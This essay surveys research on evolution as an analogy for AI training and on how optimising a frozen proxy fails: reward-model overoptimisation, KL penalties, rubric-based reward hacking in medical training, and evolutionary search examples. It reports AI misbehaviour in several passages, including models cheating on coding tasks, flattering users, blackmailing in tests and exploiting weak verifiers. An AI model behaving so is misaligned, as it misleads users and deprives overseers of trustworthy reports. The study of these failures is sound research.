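Stephen Fowler, another writer on AI safety, questioned whether evolution should count as an optimiser. He argued that it does not meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because nature contains no explicit representation of fitness. He also argued that evolution is not "conservative", a term he borrowed from physics for a force that always points down the slope of some fixed landscape. He compared evolution to a theme-park ride in which pumps keep water flowing round a level channel. A ball in the channel seems to be rolling downhill at every moment, yet it returns to where it started, as the lizards' throat colours do.

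Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered that any two things differ in countless ways, and that a difference weakens an analogy only if the argument depends on it. To show that an optimiser needs no explicit objective, he gave this line of computer code:

`y *= 1.5 - x * y * y / 2`

Repeating it brings y closer to 1/√x. If x is 4, the answer is 0.5. A starting guess of 0.4 becomes 0.472, then 0.498, and then a value very close to 0.5. The program finds the answer without calculating how wrong its guess is, and adding a line to calculate that would not change the result.

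Byrnes used AlphaZero to address Fowler's other point. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess and other games entirely by playing itself. Its opponent changes at every step of training, so the best way to play can change too. If its objective counts as fixed because it is always checkmate, then evolution's objective is also fixed, because it is always inclusive genetic fitness. AlphaZero became very strong without cycling back through old strategies, but Byrnes saw nothing in the design that guaranteed this. Another participant noted that machine learning does sometimes produce cycles. When a generator of fake images and a detector of fakes are trained against each other, they can get stuck in a loop in which the generator keeps returning to images it had abandoned.

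Byrnes added that cycles are irrelevant to the human traits people usually cite. The drives behind love, friendship and a sense of beauty seem to have been stable in early humans, unlike the lizards' throat colours. To use the lizards against the argument, a critic would have to show that selection on human motives also cycled.

Fowler said the AlphaZero example had substantially reduced his confidence. He explained that he had never meant to refute the argument about AI, only to show that the definition needed repair, and he still thought the requirement for an explicit objective should change. He also still distinguished AlphaZero's objective from fitness, because an engineer can find and alter the particular lines of code that contain the rules for checkmate. Nobody can edit fitness in this way, although someone could change an environment and so change which organisms thrive.

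### Pope's objection: two layers of learning

Quintin Pope's criticism in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) would apply even if selection had favoured the same traits for a million years. He points out that evolution changes a genome, which builds a brain, which does its own learning. He estimates that if a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. In most animals, what the brain learns is lost at death. Humans began to pass some of it on through culture, and Pope calculates that if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

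This is how Pope explains humanity's sudden rise. AI developers put most of their computation into training the network directly. They do not run billions of steps of learning in a model, delete it, and then make one small change to the next model's starting conditions. If the jump in human abilities came from a peculiarity of evolution that AI training lacks, Pope thinks it provides no evidence about whether AI will make a similar jump.

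Pope makes a similar point about goals. The CoinRun agent encountered the moved coins only after its training, but a child born today grows up with modern food, entertainment and medicine, and has never learned anything in the ancestral environment. He therefore describes ancestral and modern humans as products of different training runs. An adult who first encountered contraception at 40 would be a closer parallel to an AI in unfamiliar conditions than a child who grew up knowing about it.

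Barnett and colleagues raise the same difference as an objection to the 2025 book. Selection can influence behaviour only through the genome, which holds little information compared with a brain and none of what a person learns, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter in the network that produces the behaviour. They think raising a child is a better comparison, since a person raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it too. The book's *Resources for Chapter 4* lists the difference between gradient descent and natural selection among the questions the chapter covers, so Yudkowsky and Soares don't regard it as a fatal problem.

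Direct control makes training more precise, but it does not ensure that a system learns the intended goal. Gradient descent could adjust every parameter of the CoinRun agent, and the agent still learned to go to the right. Similarly, a child whose parents punish every lie they discover may become good at lying instead of honest.

According to a summary of *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that selection also failed to make people care about fitness because ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness to which it could attach a desire. AI systems, by contrast, learn a great deal about human values from their training data. One reply is that early humans surely understood what grandchildren were. Wanting as many grandchildren as possible would have been a much better guide to fitness than wanting comfort or status, yet few people plan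 their lives around it. So having a concept of the right goal isn't enough to make a mind pursue it.

### How much evidence is one species?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, replied to Pope in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He argues that if human abilities had grown gradually over millions of years, and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness, everyone would have treated this as reassuring news about AI. He concludes that the opposite finding must be at least slightly worrying.

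His logic is sound as long as humans could have turned out differently, but it doesn't establish how worried to be. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI training tends to produce stray goals. Assume that humans were certain to end up indifferent to fitness if it does. Pope would say that they were almost certain to end up that way even if it doesn't, because of evolution's two layers. If this second probability is 95%, the human example raises the probability of stray goals in AI only from 50% to 51%. If it is 50%, the probability of stray goals rises to 67%. Most of the disagreement about evolution as evidence is over the second probability, which nobody has a good way to measure from a single species.

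Mowshowitz also finds little comfort in separate training runs. If a new run on new data can produce a mind with different priorities, then much depends on the details of each run, and developers keep training new systems on new data with new methods. He cites Byrnes's observation that language models in 2023 could not learn autonomously as humans and AlphaZero do, but that later ones probably would. A model that kept learning for long periods after training would have a second layer of learning, so it would resemble a human brain more closely than it does in Pope's comparison.

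Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain that the book's chapter on training contains almost no evidence from actual AI systems. They take six examples from its online appendix, including models that cheated on coding tasks, flattered users or resorted to blackmail in tests, and argue that these are recognisably human faults. If so, the examples support the theory that AIs have human-like drives better than the book's theory that their drives are alien. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and their essay is partly a defence of their own work.

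A comment in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* disputes how human the behaviour was. One chatbot developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it online. Another reacted to faulty instructions by calling itself "MechaHitler", which almost no ordinary person would do. Neither side's examples establish what goals a much more capable system would have, but they do show faults that developers neither asked for nor predicted in detail. That is enough to support the weak version of the argument, but the book's claim of "vanishingly unlikely" needs much more support.

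### A constant criterion can still be the wrong one

Sotala's optimism depends on what developers hold constant. He describes training an AI to care about human values, but developers can't score caring directly, so they score the AI's answers and actions instead. The constant criterion is therefore usually a proxy.

A breeder who wants gentle dogs might test every puppy by leaving it with a stranger for ten minutes, and breed only the ones that stay calm. After 50 generations, nearly all the puppies would pass. Some may be gentle everywhere, while others are calm with a stranger in a quiet room but bite children who pull their tails. Both kinds pass the test, so repeating it for another 50 generations would not separate them.

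The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested breeding as a better comparison than natural selection. He thinks that if intelligent and friendly people kept carefully breeding for friendliness, the process would plausibly work until the results were far beyond present human abilities. But such breeders would revise their test as problems appeared. If an animal that had passed the test bit a child, for example, they would start testing how the animals behave around children. The comparison is therefore much more encouraging about supervision that continues and improves than about a test that nobody revises.

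A system that learns its criterion accurately can also be more dangerous than one that learns it poorly. If a chatbot's training rewards answers that people like, and the chatbot comes to care about being liked, the training has worked exactly as Sotala hopes. The chatbot will flatter people whenever flattery pleases them more than the truth. If it had instead picked up a habit of honesty, because honest answers usually scored well, it would have served its users better even though it had not learned the criterion.

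Pope's answer to the ice-cream example faces the same difficulty. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he argues that people come to seek out ice cream because eating it activates their reward circuits, so developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. An objector asks whether this means they should "use the true reward function". Pope replies that this would be enough, but admits that it isn't easy, especially since modern systems often learn from reward functions whose exact shape nobody knows.

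Developers do have one advantage over natural selection, as Fowler continued to maintain. They can change a criterion that rewards flattery and train the system again. But they have to discover the fault first, and a high score won't reveal it, because flattery helps raise the score.

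## Why does optimising a frozen proxy make it fail?

Mayflies lay eggs on asphalt because people changed their environment by building roads. A frozen proxy can also fail in an unchanged environment, because the search for high scores leads to cases unlike those its makers used to fit it.

Suppose a bakery's customers like cakes with 300 grams of sugar best, but the bakery only asks them to rate cakes with 100 to 200 grams. Their ratings rise from 5 to 8 over that range, and a straight line fits them well. The bakery then stops asking customers and lets a program choose recipes by the line's predictions.

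| Sugar (grams) | Predicted rating | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 200 | 8 | 8 |
| 300 | 11 | 9 |
| 400 | 14 | 8 |
| 500 | 17 | 5 |

Nothing keeps the program within the range of the bakery's data, since the line predicts a higher rating for every extra gram. The cakes improve up to 300 grams, so the method seems to work at first. Beyond that point, the predicted ratings keep rising while the cakes get worse, even though nobody's taste has changed.

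Real recipes have many ingredients, and a proxy will overrate some unfamiliar combinations and underrate others. These errors don't cancel out, because the program keeps the overrated recipes and drops the underrated ones. It then builds its next recipes from those it kept, which can lead it further towards combinations that the proxy overrates.

However, picking overrated candidates is not enough to make quality fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, where normally distributed noise inflates the best scores, quality rises more slowly than the score but never declines. A decline requires a different kind of error, such as one that grows as the search moves away from the data.

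### A search that dimmed a glowing protein

Green fluorescent protein, a chain of amino acids from a jellyfish, glows under blue light. Changing a few of the amino acids can make it brighter or dimmer. Biologists have measured the brightness of many variants, so researchers can check a proxy's predictions against those measurements.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, fitted a proxy to sequences close to the natural one, then used it without updating it to guide a search over a much wider range. As the selected sequences moved away from the centre of the training data, the proxy's scores rose to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. The protein's chemistry was the same throughout. An engineer who looked only at the scores would have seen steady progress.

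Liu and colleagues used this single demonstration to motivate their method of updating evaluators during a search, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. But it has an advantage over most experiments with language models, because brightness is a physical measurement and not a score from another model.

A proxy can go badly wrong far from its data because different causes may determine the outcome there. Liu and colleagues give the example of a computer network, which loses few packets of data until traffic exceeds its capacity and then abruptly becomes congested. Measurements taken in light traffic, however precise, contain little information about congestion.

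### Objectives that leave something out

Designers can also create a faulty proxy by leaving out something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with limited resources where the objective includes only some of the attributes people value. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising such an objective indefinitely makes people's overall utility arbitrarily low.

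Suppose a school divides 10 hours a week between exam practice (e) and everything else (o). The timetable's value is ln e + ln o, but the school's objective counts only exam practice. The value rises from 2.8 at 2 hours of practice to 3.2 at 5 hours, then falls to 2.2 at 9 hours and −2.3 at 9.99. It keeps falling without limit as o approaches zero.

This result depends on practice competing with other lessons for time, and on a value function in which no amount of practice can make up for losing everything else. If the value were √e + √o, the timetable would start at 4.2 and could never fall below 3.2. Leaving an attribute out of the proxy therefore does the most damage when the attribute is essential and the optimiser can use it up to raise the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better if the objective can refer to the full state of the world or they can update it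 over time.

A proxy is "unhackable" if raising it never lowers the true reward. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024), Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be unhackable, whatever the environment or the true reward. A proxy is trivial if it gives every policy the same score or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

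The guarantee has to cover every policy a system could follow, including random mixtures of actions. An imperfect proxy may well rank a short list of policies correctly. So the theorem implies that a designer can't rule out failure without knowing which policies the optimiser will compare, but not that every proxy will fail in use.

### Where the turning point comes from

Karwowski and colleagues also explain why optimising a proxy may help at first and then do harm. For tasks with a finite number of situations and actions, they describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later steps. Each policy is then a point, and the points fill a shape with flat sides. A reward function corresponds to a direction across this shape, so the true reward and the proxy are two directions with an angle between them.

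In two dimensions, this resembles a hiker in a fenced field who wants to get as far north as possible but has a compass that points north-east instead of north. At first, every 100 metres walked north-east takes the hiker 71 metres north. Then the hiker reaches a fence that runs 20° south of east. Every 100 metres along it still gains 42 metres towards the north-east, which is progress by the compass, but takes the hiker 34 metres south.

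If the fence had slanted 10° towards the north instead, following it would have gained 82 metres to the north-east and 17 to the north. Boundaries therefore don't always cause a decline, but they are more likely to when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is large. Each new boundary also slows progress on the proxy, so the risk grows as optimisation continues.

This suggests a rule for stopping. If the angle is at most θ, Karwowski and colleagues advise stopping as soon as

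(J₁(next) − J₁(now)) / distance < sin θ × ‖R₁‖

Here J₁ is a policy's total proxy reward, the distance is measured between the two policies' points, and ‖R₁‖ is the steepness of the proxy. For the hiker, θ is 45° and sin θ is 0.71. Under the rule, the hiker stops at the first fence, where progress is only 0.42 metres per metre walked, and follows the second, where it is 0.82.

The rule is cautious because it has to work for every possible true reward within the angle θ. If the hiker had really wanted to go east, which is also 45° from north-east, following the first fence would have taken them 94 metres east for every 100 metres walked. By stopping at the fence, they would have missed that progress.

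Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas in small artificial environments, such as grids with a cliff along one edge, using proxies made by mixing the true reward with a random one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward dropped from its peak as optimisation increased. Early stopping prevented every drop but reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment. Real proxies aren't random mixtures, so the 19.3% doesn't estimate how often they fail. The experiments do show that further optimisation is often harmful, but not always.

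### Reward models for chatbots

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer one answer to another is 1/(1 + e^(−D)), where D is the difference in their scores, so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard objective for training the chatbot on these scores:

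average reward − τ × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot's answer probabilities have drifted from the starting policy's, and τ sets the strength of the penalty on this drift. Developers include the penalty because the chatbot might otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

Gao and colleagues measured how such training goes wrong. Because collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, they replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this "gold" model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller proxies on the labels. They then optimised language models against each frozen proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

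They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. In both, the gold score first rose and later fell as the proxy score went up. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

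The constant α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how quickly they diminish. In best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

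Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline was gentler. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Surprisingly, a larger policy didn't exploit the proxy sooner. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers are always better in that data, a reward model may learn that length is always good, and optimisation will then produce answers that are far too long. They had seen this in other experiments.

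These experiments date from 2022 and used GPT-3 family models for both the proxies and the gold standard, so the two may share mistakes that people would notice. The models were also too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for models that can. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these results, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

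### When a penalty for drifting doesn't help

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. For a given amount of drift, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings. For some kinds of error, the penalty doesn't limit the damage.

The penalty discourages turning rare answers into common ones, but it grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. Suppose the proxy overrates an answer from the starting policy by more than t points with probability 1/t³. It then overrates one answer in 10¹⁸ by more than a million points. A chatbot that gives such answers 0.1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 1,000 points or more. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.03, and its users get almost the same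 answers as before.

The problem gets worse if training continues. If τ is 1, a chatbot that gives only these answers loses 41 points to the penalty and gains over a million. The penalised objective therefore favours abandoning every useful answer.

Statisticians call such errors heavy-tailed, because extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by δ points would require a KL divergence of at least δ²/2. A gain of 1 point would require at least 0.5 and a gain of 10 at least 50, so the penalty would soon outweigh the benefit. Limiting scores to a range such as 0 to 10 also prevents large gains from rare answers, since answers given 0.1% of the time could then add at most 0.01 points to the average. A penalty for drifting is therefore most useful when the starting policy is already good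 and the proxy can't make enormous errors.

### Training on checklists

No program can check most answers to medical questions, so developers have begun to train models with rubrics, which list the requirements for a good answer. Another language model, the verifier, decides which requirements an answer meets, and the reward is a weighted average of its verdicts.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked the verifier's verdicts with a panel of three leading models from different companies. Every 25 training steps, they took the requirements that the verifier had newly marked as met and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

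With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong one, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weak verifier's errors also hurt performance on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak verifier improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450, while the model trained with the strong verifier kept improving.

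The errors were mostly mundane. A verifier might accept an answer that met half of a two-part requirement, or give credit for a claim that the answer only implied. The weak verifier made about seven times as many such errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. So the models made more use of weaknesses that were there from the start, rather than discovering ever more exotic tricks.

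These weaknesses occur together in real training, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give the judge known biases so they can observe when a model starts to exploit each one.

Even a perfect verifier can't correct a bad rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the panel using the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong verifier to the untrained one on 85.8% of medical questions. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training improved completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but reduced factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

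About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. Listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, since a longer answer can cover more of the listed points while losing brevity and accuracy, which the rubrics barely count. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

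Adding up points in a rubric can also rank a worse answer higher. Suppose an answer about chest pain earns 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and 2 points for each of four minor details. An answer with every detail but no ambulance scores 8 out of 13, while one with the ambulance and a single detail scores 7. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) analyses this problem, in which meeting easy requirements makes up for missing a critical one, and considers grouping requirements so that an answer must meet all of them to earn any credit.

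### Would less optimisation or a better proxy be enough?

Both remedies work in some cases. The bakery could stop at 300 grams, or it could collect ratings over a wider range and replace its straight line with a curve.

Stopping early works if developers use something other than the proxy score to decide when to stop. With the weak verifier, the proxy score was still at or near its highest at the end of training, long after the panel's score had peaked. Developers can measure true quality from time to time, or use Karwowski and colleagues' rule if they can put a limit on the proxy's error. If they set that limit too low, they may do no better than if they had never stopped. Stopping early also finds only the best point on the path the optimiser took, which may be far from the best available.

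Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that can be measured without an outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric provided, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. As training teaches the model to meet the rubric unprompted, the gap between the two probabilities shrinks. The gap stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. But the panel's score comes from the same rubric. With the strong verifier, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, so it didn't indicate that judges without the rubric would prefer the untrained model.

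A better proxy helps when errors come from misapplying a sound standard. Replacing the weak verifier with the strong one cut the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The remaining loss probably reflects what the rubrics leave out, which a more accurate verifier can't supply. *RubricArmor* (2026) therefore tries to repair defects in rubrics before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits requirements during training, which makes it harder for a model to fit one fixed checklist.

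A proxy also has to be accurate for the candidates that the search will reach. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal accuracy on held-out data withstand optimisation about equally well, so testing on held-out data is of some use. But the bakery's line would have passed any test on cakes with 100 to 200 grams of sugar. To find its fault, the bakery would have had to bake some of the cakes the program recommended and ask customers to taste them.

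## Do changing tasks and opponents produce more robust solutions?

Developers can change the conditions a system faces instead of repairing the proxy, so that a narrow trick no longer earns a high score. The researchers who moved the coin in a few CoinRun levels did this on a small scale. Other experimenters have made larger changes, giving evolving programs new opponents, alternating goals or shifting physical conditions. Some of these changes help a great deal, and others only disrupt the search.

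### The Red Queen in Core War

Leigh Van Valen proposed, to explain an extinction pattern he found in fossils, that species have to keep evolving just to keep up with their rivals, prey and parasites, which are evolving too. Foxes may get faster for a thousand generations and catch no more rabbits than before. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

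*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) sets up a race of this kind between computer programs in Core War, a 1984 game in which players write short programs called warriors. A simulator places the warriors in a shared ring of memory, typically 8,000 cells with one instruction each, and runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. Code and data occupy the same memory, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's code. If it writes an instruction called DAT where the opponent is about to execute, the opponent's process ends. Some warriors scatter DATs throughout memory, some copy themselves to many places, and others search for the opponent before attacking.

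In a battle between N warriors that lasts T steps, warrior i scores

Fitness(i) = Σ (N/T) × Aᵢ / (A₁ + … + A_N)

where the sum runs over all the steps, and each A is 1 while that warrior is alive and 0 afterwards. In other words, the survivors at each step share N/T points equally. If two warriors both last to the end, each scores 1. If one kills the other halfway through, the winner gets 0.5 for the first half and 1 for the second, and the loser gets 0.5 in total.

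A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the warriors and proposed changes to them. Its unaided attempts beat only 1.7% of 294 human-written warriors on average. Kumar and colleagues then ran a separate 1,000-iteration search against each of the 294. Together, the resulting warriors could beat or tie with 96.3% of the human ones. But each one beat or tied with only 27.9% on average, because it had adapted to a single opponent.

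The Digital Red Queen algorithm keeps adding opponents. It starts with one warrior, w₀, and searches for a second, w₁, that does well against it. The next round searches for a w₂ that does well in battles with both, and so on, so that

w_t = the warrior w with the highest expected Fitness(w; w₀, …, w_{t−1})

The earlier champions never change. Kumar and colleagues ran the algorithm from 96 starting warriors and tested the champions one-on-one against 317 held-out human-written warriors. Over the rounds, the average champion beat or tied with a growing share of them. One champion, which they picked out as a strong example, beat or tied with 84.5%.

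Some of this improvement may come from longer searching. Each round begins with the earlier champions, so a late warrior has many more iterations behind it than a specialist. But the average rose even when each new warrior trained only against the latest champion, so the improvement did not depend on facing many opponents.

The champions of separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The trend was weak and appeared only when they pooled many runs, but it suggests that Core War has a style of play that works against most opponents. In a game without such a style, changing the opponents could not lead to a general solution.

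Kumar and colleagues describe the objective as changing, but they scored every round with the same formula, which they had written themselves. Only the opponents changed, and this changed which trait was favoured, just as the favoured colour of the moths changed when the soot cleared. New opponents can expose a warrior that survives by a narrow trick, but they can't correct a formula that leaves out something people want.

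### Goals that share parts

In 2005, the systems biologists Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reported that alternating goals can lead evolution to build systems from separable parts. In one example, they evolved logic circuits to detect whether exactly one of the inputs x and y was on and exactly one of w and z was on. Every 20 generations, the goal switched between requiring both conditions and requiring at least one. The circuits evolved one part for each pair of inputs and a third part that combined the results, and they could adapt to each switch with a few mutations to their connections. With a constant goal, evolution typically produced a slightly smaller circuit with no separable parts.

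In *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) measured how many generations a random population needs to reach a given goal. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) summarise the results in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*. Populations reached a goal much faster when the goals varied and shared the same sub-problems, and the speed-up was greater for harder goals. If a goal takes T generations under constant conditions, the speed-up grows roughly as T^0.7. A goal that takes ten times as long under constant conditions therefore gets about five times the speed-up, so it takes only about twice as long when goals vary.

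The 2009 paper explains this with a small model. In simplified form, a system has two inputs and produces the output

a × (first input) + b × (second input)

One goal requires an output of 1 when both inputs are 1, so a + b must equal 1. The other requires an output of 1 when the inputs are 1 and −1, so a − b must equal 1. The model also applies a small penalty proportional to a² + b².

If only the first goal ever applies, the best solution is a = b = ½, which costs half as much as a = 1 and b = 0. Evolution soon finds a pair that adds up to 1, but then moves slowly towards the lowest-cost pair because pairs that add up to 1 differ only in their small cost. The resulting solution is fragile because it outputs 0 when the second goal applies. If the goals alternate, the system moves quickly to a = 1 and b = 0, the only pair that satisfies both goals and one that neither goal alone would single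 out.

The researchers chose the goals in this model to have a solution in common. Kashtan and colleagues report that randomly varying goals with no shared sub-problems usually disrupted the search and rarely sped it up. *Facilitated Variation* similarly concludes that genomes that evolved under varying goals retain information about those goals, which prepares them for new goals only if the new ones are related to the old.

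Alternating targets do not always produce modular solutions, meaning ones with separable parts. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulations of hosts and parasites in which the target kept switching. Modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, or in a variant where only half of the relevant genes were involved in the contest.

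Even when the method works, Kashtan's circuits fail each time the goal switches and then need some generations to recover. They adapt quickly, which is useful if evolution continues, but a system that stops learning before people use it has to cope with new conditions immediately.

### How often should conditions change?

In *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*, Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2017) tested whether evolved solutions could cope with changed conditions immediately. They evolved small neural networks to keep two poles hinged to the top of a cart upright by driving the cart back and forth. The slope of the ground, its friction and the cart's starting state varied from trial to trial. A network's score was the fraction of time it kept the cart and poles within bounds, averaged over its trials.

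Some populations faced the same list of trials throughout, others got a new random list every generation, and others got a new list every 100 generations. At the end, all networks took a test of 1,000 random trials. With the best settings for each condition, networks whose list stayed the same scored 659 out of 1,000, those whose list changed every generation scored 710, and those whose list changed every 100 generations scored 760.

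Networks trained on a constant list did best when it contained 200 trials, while those in the other two conditions needed only 25. Lengthening the constant list beyond 200 made the results worse. Milano and colleagues had capped the total number of evaluations, so longer lists left fewer generations in which to evolve. Replacing a short list from time to time gave better results than making one long list as varied as possible.

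Milano and colleagues attribute the advantage of the 100-generation interval to a balance between change and stability. A mutation needs time to spread and combine with others, and a new list every generation interrupts this. The bakery's program had a similar problem when it jumped to each day's sales and copied the effects of the weather. Networks with the 100-generation lists changed more over time, both in their connections and in which trials they could handle, and networks that changed more tended to perform better. This correlation doesn't establish the cause. The researchers also tested a rival explanation, that changing the list eventually produces an especially helpful set of trials, and found no sign of such sets.

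Changing the list every 10, 25, 50, 100 or 200 generations worked about equally well, and intervals of 500 or more worked less well. But the right interval in another system will depend on how fast it learns. The training lists and the test came from the same ranges, with slopes of up to 15 degrees, so the experiment doesn't show how the networks would cope with steeper hills.

### When a correct goal misleads the search

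Suppose a robot has to reach the exit of a maze and scores 1 divided by its final distance from the exit. It starts 10 cells away, with a wall in between, and scores 0.1 if it doesn't move. One robot drives straight at the wall, ends up 3 cells from the exit and scores 0.33. Another starts along the only route around the wall, but is 20 cells from the exit when its time runs out and scores 0.05. Selection keeps the robot that drove at the wall and discards the one that was following the route to the exit.

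Researchers call such a scoring rule deceptive. The maze hasn't changed, and the score is correctly highest at the exit, unlike the bakery's straight line, which gave its highest scores to bad cakes. The rule's only fault is that it scores the route to the exit wrongly. *To know the objective is not (necessarily) to know the objective function* (2018) describes the mistake as confusing the objective with the objective function, and notes that it can also happen when the objective does change.

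In 2008, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search, which ignores the exit and scores each robot by how far its final position is from those of other robots, in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones. Robots that crowd together at the wall therefore score badly, while a robot that ends up somewhere new scores well even if it is further from the exit. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, report that novelty search solved deceptive mazes more often, sooner and with simpler neural networks than a search that rewarded progress towards the exit.

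Woolley and Stanley looked for the same effect in pictures. On the website Picbreeder, visitors chose images they liked from a small set, the software bred new images from those, and other visitors could breed further from the results. One line of images produced a convincing skull in 74 generations. The skull's ancestors resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the people who selected them weren't looking for a skull.

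The researchers then used six Picbreeder images as targets. They kept the same breeding software but replaced the human visitors with a formula that scored each image by its resemblance to the target. They ran the search 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations per run, with ten times Picbreeder's population. The search recreated a very simple image in 14 runs, a crescent in 11 and an eye in one, but never recreated the skull or the other two images. The run that recreated the eye took 4,840 generations, compared with the original 12.

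The formula worked when little had to evolve. When the researchers supplied the right network for the simplest image and left only its five connection strengths to evolve, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. The harder images were a problem because their ancestors looked nothing like them. A more accurate measure of resemblance would therefore have penalised those ancestors even more. Even the successful runs built the target from small patches, and their networks were two to four times as large as the originals.

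This comparison is uneven because Picbreeder's visitors would have been just as pleased with a car or a butterfly, whereas the automated search had to find one particular skull. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that the software found the skull only once, but reply that we should judge a search by whether it keeps producing interesting things. That standard is fair for exploration but of little use to an engineer who needs a particular result. Their stronger evidence is that people who came to Picbreeder with a specific image in mind often found it frustrating, so human judgement alone doesn't explain the site's success.

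If nobody knows which intermediate steps to reward, a search might discover that too. Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz (2019), in *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)*, evolved a population of robot controllers alongside a population of objective functions. Each objective function consists of two numbers between 0 and 1, a and b, and gives a controller the score

a × (1 / distance to the exit) + b × novelty

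Every objective function scores every controller, and a controller's final score is the highest it receives. Sipper and colleagues ran each method 500 times on two mazes.

| Method | Successes, first maze | Successes, harder maze |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the exit only | 0 | 0 |
| Random controllers | 9 | 0 |
| Novelty search | 322 | 10 |
| SAFE | 328 | 17 |
| Fixed equal mix of distance and novelty | 307 | 17 |

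Rewarding closeness to the exit did worse on the first maze than picking controllers at random. But a fixed mix did about as well as SAFE, so the results give little reason to evolve the objective function. SAFE also allows less variety in objective functions than its design suggests. A controller keeps its highest score, and increasing a or b can only raise that score, so the objective functions that determine scores are mostly those with a and b both near 1. Among the successful objective functions, b averaged about 0.98 or 0.99 and a about 0.84.

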